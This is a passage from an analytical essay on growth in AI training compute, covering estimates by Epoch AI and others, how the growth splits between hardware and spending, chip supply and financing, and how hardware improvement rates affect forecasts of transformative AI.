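| 72 ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
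| 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | Epoch AI |
| Ten largest, with the two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months | Epoch AI |
| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | Epoch AI |
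| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

A forecaster in 2020 could not have known which growth rate to use. Epoch AI calculates from the data available just before GPT-3 that training compute was growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Growth at those rates from GPT-3 would put the largest model in December 2023 between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Growth of 4-fold a year would give 4 × 10²⁵ and 5-fold would give 8 × 10²⁵, both close to that estimate. But this is a weak test, because Epoch AI derived the 4-fold and 5-fold rates partly from the same models.

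Changes in number format have only a small effect on these trends. Epoch AI and OpenAI count an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 16-bit operation needs fewer computing resources. Developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019. If 16-bit operations counted half as much, and all developers had switched to them between 2010 and 2024, growth over that period would fall from 4.1-fold to about 3.9-fold a year. The choice of format matters much more for hardware growth rates, which are far lower.

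The current figure of 5-fold a year since 2020 is for frontier language models only, and Epoch AI gives it a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Because growth compounds, five years at 4-fold a year gives about a 1,000-fold increase, while five years at 6-fold gives almost 7,800-fold.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Two models are enough for a rough check. GPT-3 used about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The increase is about 1,600-fold in 5.1 years:

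1,600^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.25

Training compute at the frontier therefore grew 4.25-fold a year between these two models. At 25 percent a year, it would have grown only about threefold over the period (1.25^5.1 ≈ 3.1). Even at 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's recent rate for performance per dollar, it would have grown less than eightfold.

The result is at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, probably because GPT-3 is a high starting point. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters for every token. A trend line through the five largest language models starts lower, at the typical large model of early 2020. This may also explain why Epoch AI reports a rise of about 10,000-fold for the top five since 2020, compared with 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

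The estimate for Grok 4 is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI put its training at 246 million H100-hours, based on details about its predecessor, Grok 3, and on public statements from xAI, which Epoch describes as often vague. At full 16-bit speed, that many chip-hours would provide 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57 percent utilisation. This is above the usual range for large runs, but could be explained if xAI did some of the training with faster 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute would have grown 4.0-fold a year since GPT-3.

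Even if Grok 4's true training compute were three times higher or lower than the estimate, the annual growth factor would be 5.3 or 3.4, respectively. Both are far above any measured rate of hardware improvement.

### GPT-5 and the limits of the measure

OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. At that pace GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year.

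*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to refine how it behaves and solves problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made more post-training far more valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

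In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more specialised training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

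The fivefold trend tracks the largest models rather than the best ones, so GPT-5 does not contradict it. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency partly explains this difference, and anyone who uses the trend to forecast what AI can do has to allow for it.

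The size of the drop is uncertain. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI's earlier estimate for GPT-4.5, inferred from test scores, was only 6.4 × 10²⁵, about the same as the later figure for GPT-5.

Post-training also makes it less clear what belongs to a training run. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, 2 to produce the token and 6 to learn from it. Some methods also require an unchanged copy of the model to evaluate the token, which brings the total to 10.

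An outsider can easily calculate the compute used in reinforcement learning if they know how many tokens the model generated. Estimating it from the number of chips and the training time is harder than for pre-training, because chips often run at a much lower share of their peak speed when generating text. Applying a typical pre-training utilisation to a long period of reinforcement learning will probably give too high an estimate.

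Epoch AI points out another unclear case, in which a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It is debatable whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one. Counting it would give some small models very high compute totals, and the same compute could be counted for several models. AlphaGo Zero raised a related question years earlier, since most of its compute went into generating its own data, and researchers did count that compute.

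The definition excludes experiments, although they can use more compute than the final run. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Total development compute therefore probably increased from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though the final run was smaller.

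Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Using a total avoids having to decide where a training run begins and ends, but it gives no figure for any single model.

### Missing estimates for 2026

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction because there is no public estimate of their training compute.

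The same is true of other closed models from 2026. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest in Epoch AI's data. If the record had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Several of Epoch AI's reports from early November to early December 2026 cover chips, data centres and spending on compute, but none from that period estimates the training compute of a closed 2026 model.

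Counts of large models show the same gap. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projected that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027. The mid-2026 list on *Power & grid demand* has only three. Some of the shortfall could reflect slower growth, since developers shifted their effort to post-training. But developers have also disclosed less, and the test-score method doesn't work for reasoning models, so many large runs may have no estimate.

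When Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November 2026, it still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year. The evidence for this rate is good up to mid-2025, but the rate for 2026 is mostly an extrapolation. The public data for 2026 are consistent with either continued fivefold growth or a considerable slowdown.

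## Where the growth in training compute came from

Training compute can grow fivefold a year while hardware improves by a quarter or a half, because developers have also used more chips, run them for longer and spent much more money. We can divide the growth among its causes by counting either chips and hours or dollars.

### Chips, speed and time

Epoch AI estimated trends for three of the factors that determine training compute, using the ten largest models at each release since 2018:

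| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Product of the three medians | 3.65× | | 100% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

The shares come from logarithms because the quantities multiply. Increases of 69, 53 and 41 percent add up to 163 percent, but together they raise compute by 265 percent. Dividing up that total directly doesn't work either, because the answer depends on the order of the steps. If the extra chips come first, they raise compute from 1 to 1.69, a gain of 0.69. If they come last, they raise it from 2.16 to 3.65, a gain of 1.49. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, so the order no longer matters:

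log 3.65 = log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41

0.562 ≈ 0.228 + 0.185 + 0.149

The number of chips therefore accounts for 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41 percent, of the orders of magnitude gained. (The shares in the table add up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

The product of the medians is 3.65-fold a year, lower than the 4.17-fold growth in compute. Over five years, the first rate gives a 640-fold increase and the second about 1,260-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Developers who disclose which chip they used don't always disclose how many they used, or for how long, so each trend covers a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three values for every model that has all of them and fitted a single trend to the products, it got 4.27-fold a year. The difference from 4.17 is not statistically significant.

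Epoch AI left out rising utilisation because only 22 models have an estimate and the interval includes no growth. Among those models, utilisation increased about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7 percent of the growth in compute. However, the trend of 4.27 already matches the growth in compute without any contribution from utilisation.

The breakdown changes little if Epoch AI counts the largest five or fifteen models instead of ten, or starts the data a year earlier or later. The main exceptions are that the increase in the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth among the top five, and that speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year if the data start in 2017.

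### Spending and computing per dollar

The same growth is also the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. For compute to grow fivefold a year, each dollar has to buy 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute every year. That 43 percent increase is between the 30 to 40 percent that fits several chip generations and the 49 percent measured since 2023.

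A hardware rate of 25 percent would account for a much smaller part:

log 1.25 ÷ log 5 = 0.097 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 14%

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, always with fivefold growth in compute.

| Annual gain in compute per dollar | Growth in spending required | Hardware's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0× | 14% |
| 32% | 3.8× | 17% |
| 43% | 3.5× | 22% |
| 49% | 3.4× | 25% |

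Spending explains at least three quarters of the growth at any of these rates. Over five years, compute grows 3,125-fold. At 25 percent a year, hardware contributes a factor of 3 and spending a factor of about 1,000. At 49 percent, the factors are 7 and about 430. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

In the count in dollars, hardware's share is mostly smaller than the 27 percent for speed per chip, because only this count reflects the rise in chip prices.

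Multiplying 3.5-fold growth in spending by 1.43-fold growth in compute per dollar gives the estimated 5-fold growth in compute, but this match is not an independent test. Researchers usually estimate the cost of a training run from its chip-hours and the price of the chips, so any error in the chip-hours affects both cost and compute. The match also depends on the growth rate used for compute per dollar. At the long-run rate of 32 percent, 3.5-fold growth in spending would give 4.6-fold growth in compute, which is still within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6.

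### An earlier estimate of training cost

The earlier study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training cost rose more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Another version of the paper gives the same rate with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

They selected 45 models that were among the ten largest when released, up to the end of 2023. A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost during it, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve in price-performance, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38 percent, a year:

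Hardware cost of a run ≈ value at the start × 0.32 per year × length of the run in years

The 0.32 is the same rate in continuous form, 0.14 × ln 10. For example, a cluster that cost $800 million, built from chips that have been on the market for two years, is now worth 800 ÷ 1.38² ≈ $420 million. A three-month run then costs 420 × 0.32 × 0.25 ≈ $34 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate similar figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, with $800 million for the hardware and $40 million for the final run, including electricity.

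Other ways of measuring cost also gave growth below 3.5-fold:

- Renting the same chips from a cloud company would have cost about twice as much on average, but this cost grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year.
- The purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5-fold a year.
- Without models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate, the cost of the final run grew 2.9-fold.

The rate is most likely lower because of the choice of models and years. Cottier and colleagues included every kind of model and started in 2016, while the fivefold trend covers language models since 2020. Their data include AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017 at an estimated $600,000, which flattens the cost trend as it does the compute trend. Multiplying 2.4 by their hardware rate of 1.38 gives growth in compute of 3.3-fold a year, which equals Epoch AI's rate for the ten largest models after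 2018 when the two AlphaGo models are included. The two cost estimates therefore correspond to different compute trends. A forecaster shouldn't combine 2.4-fold growth in cost with fivefold growth in compute, because compute per dollar would then have to more than double every year.

Training runs are also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated the whole cost, including experiments, of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research staff, which doesn't fall when chips get cheaper, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, including equity. Energy accounted for only 2 to 6 percent.

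### A check against computing clusters

Data on computing clusters allow a partly separate check, because they describe the machines rather than the models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
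|---|---|---|
| Performance of the cluster, 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power requirement | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

Performance per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3 a year, close to the long-run rate for chips. In logarithmic terms, that is about 30 percent of the growth in the clusters' performance. Dividing performance by power gives 1.25, less than the 1.34 in the table, but most of the difference is due to rounding, because power doubled every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year rather than 2.

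The fitted trend is more reliable than a comparison of two machines. Summit, the leading supercomputer in 2019, belonged to the US government, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus was about 57 times as fast and 35 times as expensive, so performance per dollar rose only 1.6-fold. (A footnote in the paper gives a speed for Summit that is ten times too high. At that speed, Colossus would be less than six times as fast.) Public projects often get larger discounts on hardware, so Summit was probably cheap for its time.

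The cost data are uncertain even for the full sample. Pilz and colleagues often had to estimate costs with a formula adapted from Cottier and colleagues. They expect nine in ten estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Their dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI clusters by performance.

The speed of clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, but training compute grew four- to fivefold, mainly because training runs got longer. Pilz and colleagues use a figure of 1.4-fold a year for the growth in run length. The speed of company-owned clusters, measured in the fastest number format each chip supports, grew 3.0-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 4.2-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models from 2018 to 2024. Developers also had spare capacity, because the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest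 training runs required throughout the period.

Longer runs also explain part of the difference between the 1.9-fold growth in cluster cost and Cottier and colleagues' 2.4-fold growth in training cost. Pilz and colleagues also cite rising staff costs, apparently by mistake, because the 2.4-fold figure covers only hardware and electricity. The purchase price of training hardware, which doesn't depend on how long a run lasts, still grew 2.5-fold a year. The remaining difference is probably because Cottier and colleagues' data start earlier, when developers trained on only a small part of a large cluster.

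### How long a training run can last

Of the three physical factors, training time has the clearest limit. If training runs start at 100 days and become 1.53 times as long each year, they will last a full year after about three years. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions.

The reason is that a developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start. Another developer can wait, start with more and better chips, and finish at the same time with more compute. A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the computing power available for a run grows at a continuous rate g, and the developer has to finish by a fixed date. A run of L years then gets compute proportional to:

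L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, on a weaker cluster. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If computing power grew only because hardware improved 25 percent a year, the best length would be 1 ÷ ln 1.25, or about 4.5 years. If computing power grows 2.4-fold a year because developers also buy more chips, the best length is about 14 months. If better methods also tripled the value of each operation every year, the best length would be about six months. Epoch AI reports the same six-month limit from the most aggressive scenario in one of its earlier studies.

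The model assumes that developers can't add chips or change methods during a run. It implies that the limit on run length depends mainly on growth in spending and better methods. If spending stopped growing, longer runs would make sense again. Epoch AI likewise expects that slower investment could push runs beyond a year.

Epoch AI projects that training runs will reach one year in length around March 2029. It gives two 90 percent intervals for this date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The wider interval seems more appropriate because only 19 of the 42 models in the data have an estimated training duration. If runs could last three years, they would reach that limit around 2031.

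Once training time stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power developers use at one time. Epoch AI estimates that this power grows 3.2-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.3 to 4.3), compared with 4.8-fold for training compute in the same analysis. The medians since 2018 give a lower rate, 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4-fold. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

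Spreading a run across sites also helps with electricity. If the trends for leading clusters continued until June 2030, the largest would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint and think companies could probably obtain the chips and the money.

### What the laboratories spend

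In late 2026, spending on compute was still growing about as fast as the training-cost trend requires. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

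These totals also include spending on experiments and on serving customers, so they don't show how much a single training run costs. Additional spending also doesn't always buy better chips. GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 as demand exceeded supply, so a laboratory that rented the same chips as before got 23 percent less computing per dollar.

Anthropic's contracts suggest slower growth in the following year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* cites the company's amended filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. If quarterly spending kept growing fourfold a year from $10 billion, the next four quarters would cost about $102 billion. Spending $70 billion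 would mean growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

However, Anthropic has already bought more than the minimum set by the contracts. It usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customer demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at considerably higher prices.

Whether spending can keep growing depends on revenue and outside capital. Compute and infrastructure took nearly 60 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that the company's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 to 47 percent. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, enough to support fourfold growth in compute spending, but Digitec expects a further slowdown. The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between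 the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

Borrowing lets laboratories build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of these systems, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt that Broadcom partly backs pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't back pays 8.5 percent.

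Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence is good for 2026 and 2027, since investors lent much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. It is weaker for later years because the lending depends on guarantees from larger companies, which have less cash to spare. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate from June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

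### The supply of chips

The supply of AI chips limits how much computing power developers can buy, whatever their budget. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs were still growing very quickly, doubling in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

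Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI chips sold has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than current sales, which are growing 2.5-fold a year. The surge of 2023 raised the average for the stock. Its growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and will approach 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at their current rate.

The compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, while the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold, so the runs take a rising share of that stock. As long as runs become 1.5 times longer each year, the computing power they need at any moment grows 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.3-fold, and their share rises by a third each year. Once runs stop getting longer, their share doubles every year. A cluster the size of Colossus, with 200,000 H100s, was about 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Doubling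 every year, a 1 percent share would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Developers would run short much sooner, because they also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

The leading laboratories still have room to increase their share of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 at the end of 2023. The 2025 figure was 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power then in operation. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

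The largest laboratories' room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute could disappear within a few years. In Epoch AI's example, the two largest start with 20 percent of the total, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80 percent in about three years.

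After that, the laboratories' compute can't grow much faster than the industry's, and hardware progress accounts for a much larger share of the industry's growth than of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70 percent a year. Multiplying this by the recent 49 percent annual gain in performance per dollar gives 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, the same as the measured growth in chip sales. Hardware therefore contributes about 44 percent of the growth in supply, compared with at most 25 percent of the growth in training compute. If performance per dollar improved only 25 percent a year, the same growth in spending would increase supply 2.1-fold a year.

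Maintaining fourfold growth at that stage would require capital spending to grow 2.7-fold a year if hardware improved 49 percent a year, and 3.2-fold if it improved 25 percent. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029 in the first case and $10 trillion in the second. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1 percent of world output and considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

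## What the hardware rate does in a forecast

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach some level of ability by comparing two quantities: the training compute that this level requires and the compute that a developer can afford. Affordable compute is spending multiplied by the compute a dollar buys. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, so forecasters also multiply by algorithmic efficiency:

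Effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The hardware rate is the annual growth of the middle factor. How much it matters depends mainly on how fast the other two grow.

If a new training method needs only a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and each FLOP is worth three under the old method. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the compute needed to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet has fallen about threefold a year, and they cite an estimate of sixfold a year for recent models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, infer growth of 3.5-fold a year from the performance of AI agents, but their 95 percent interval runs from about 1.9 to 37. Algorithmic efficiency has probably grown much faster than computing per dollar, but its growth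 rate is far less certain.

### The rates that forecasters chose

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based the compute requirement on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 32 percent a year, and levels off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement. That is six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 60 years.

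Cotra also sketched where a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years could come from:

- more efficient transistors, a factor of 3
- chip designs specialised for AI, a factor of 6
- chip companies spreading their research costs over more years as progress slows, a factor of 2
- buyers spreading the purchase price over more years for the same reason, a factor of 2
- economies of scale and further optimisation, a factor of 2

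This works out to 28 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slightly higher rate, which would give a 256-fold improvement in 20 years. Transistors alone contribute less than 6 percent a year. Two of the factors exist only because progress slows, so Cotra expected hardware to keep getting cheaper even after it stopped getting much better. She thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

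Epoch AI's Direct Approach model from 2023 has no single hardware rate. It starts from Epoch AI's projection of GPU speed, which levels off when transistors reach their physical limits, and adds gains from specialising chips for AI. These gains grow by a median of about 26 percent a year, a value from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, and stop at 250-fold. (The published formula takes the larger of the growing gain and the limit, where a limit requires the smaller. This is presumably a misprint.)

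The Direct Approach also converts a chip's speed into total work, which depends on how long the chip stays in use. Epoch AI assumes a lifetime of 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1) years, where r is the annual growth in chip speed. A chip lasts 3.4 years if speed grows 25 percent a year, but only 2.0 years at 49 percent, because owners replace it sooner. A chip of a given speed therefore does 1.7 times as much work over its lifetime at the slower rate. This would offset most of the twofold advantage in speed that the faster rate gives after four years.

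Under its default settings, the model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030. The hardware rate has little time to affect a date that close. It matters more for later dates, which extend to 2084 at the 90th percentile, because by then spending has reached a fixed share of world output and algorithms may have reached their limit.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Its hardware rate comes from two generations of Nvidia servers. From the A100 to the H100, computing per dollar rose 2.1-fold in about three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 27 percent a year and noted that it was close to the 26 percent in Epoch AI's 2022 study. If the rate continued for 15 years, computing per dollar would rise about 38-fold,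 and five years would remain before 2043 to manufacture the chips in quantity. Their range for the 15-year rise is 10- to 100-fold, or 17 to 36 percent a year.

They also argue that progress is slowing, because computing per dollar had risen 4.1-fold in the previous generation, from the V100 to the A100. But the speeds they list for the A100 and H100 assume sparsity, which doubles the rated speed and which the V100 didn't support. Without sparsity, computing per dollar roughly doubled in each generation, so their rate of 27 percent fits six years of data instead of three, and computing per dollar shows no slowdown. Their evidence of a slowdown is better for transistors per dollar, which doubled from the V100 to the A100 and then stopped improving.

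Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, chose the highest rate. They write that computing per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, that investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year for one decade, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute per year. This rounding has the same effect as cutting the hardware rate by a third, from 50 to 33 percent (1.33 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 10). A rate of 50 percent is reasonable as a 60-year average and agrees with Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025, but it is higher than the 30 to 40 percent that fits several recent generations of AI chips.

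| Forecast | Hardware rate per year | Basis of the rate | Growth in spending per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 32% | Doubling every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold gain | Rises to at most 1% of the largest economy's output | 1.3–1.4× |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Changes over time | GPU projection plus about 26% from specialisation | About 1.5–2.5× | 2.5×, before an adjustment for the type of model |
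| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 27% | A100 to H100 | Not used | Not extrapolated |
| Genewein and colleagues | 50% | Six decades of computing | 2.5× | 3× |

Epoch AI gives the Direct Approach's spending range as an increase of "between 146% and 246% per year", which would multiply spending by about 2.5 to 3.5 each year. The historical range it cites is only 26 to 151 percent, so the numbers are more likely annual growth factors of 1.46 and 2.46.

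### How much the rate changes the answer

If spending grows by a factor s each year, FLOP per dollar by h and algorithmic efficiency by a, the time until effective compute has grown by a factor M is:

Years = log M ÷ (log s + log h + log a)

The hardware rate contributes one term to the denominator. When the other terms are large, changing it makes little difference.

If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and hardware improves 25 percent a year, training compute, excluding algorithmic progress, grows 4.4-fold a year and 366-fold in four years. If hardware improves 49 percent a year, compute grows 5.2-fold a year and 740-fold in four years. The second forecast is twice as high, but the lower rate delays reaching the same amount of compute by only about half a year. The twofold difference is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of a single model's training compute.

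If spending doesn't grow at all, a hundredfold increase takes about 21 years at 25 percent and 11.5 years at 49 percent. The next table shows the cases in between:

| Growth in spending per year | Years to 100× compute at 25% | At 40% | At 49% | Difference between 25% and 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 years |
| 2× | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 years |
| 1.2× | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 3.4 years |
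| None | 20.6 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 9.1 years |

A disagreement about hardware can also be small compared with a disagreement about how much training compute is required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders summarise Cotra's estimates of that requirement as about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude. The difference between growth of 25 and 49 percent a year compounds to only 1.5 orders of magnitude in 20 years.

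The hardware rate matters sooner in forecasts of what AI costs to run. A developer can get a larger training run by spending more, but that doesn't make an hour of AI work cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that running an AI with the computing power of a human brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware. They want this to fall about 100,000-fold, so that AI can compete with human workers. If hardware improves 38-fold, the remaining factor of about 2,600 has to come from AI that needs less compute than a brain. At 49 percent a year, hardware would improve almost 400-fold in 15 years, leaving a factor of about 250. The hardware rate therefore changes how much algorithms have to improve, but neither rate is enough without that improvement.

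Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that cheaper chips would not reduce the cost of electricity, which they put at about 10 percent of the cost of running an A100. If chips became 100 times cheaper and electricity cost the same per operation, the total cost would fall only ninefold. But Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading clusters grew 34 percent a year, a rate that would cut the electricity needed per operation about 80-fold in 15 years. Electricity would limit the fall in cost only if efficiency improved much more slowly than price-performance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect this to happen because transistors are close to physical limits on energy use.

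Genewein and colleagues calculate how running costs would change if investment stopped growing. Improvements in hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the task would cost about $1,800 after ten years if hardware improved 25 percent a year and about $300 if it improved 49 percent. Algorithms account for most of the fall in both cases.

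### Forecasts of a slowdown in spending

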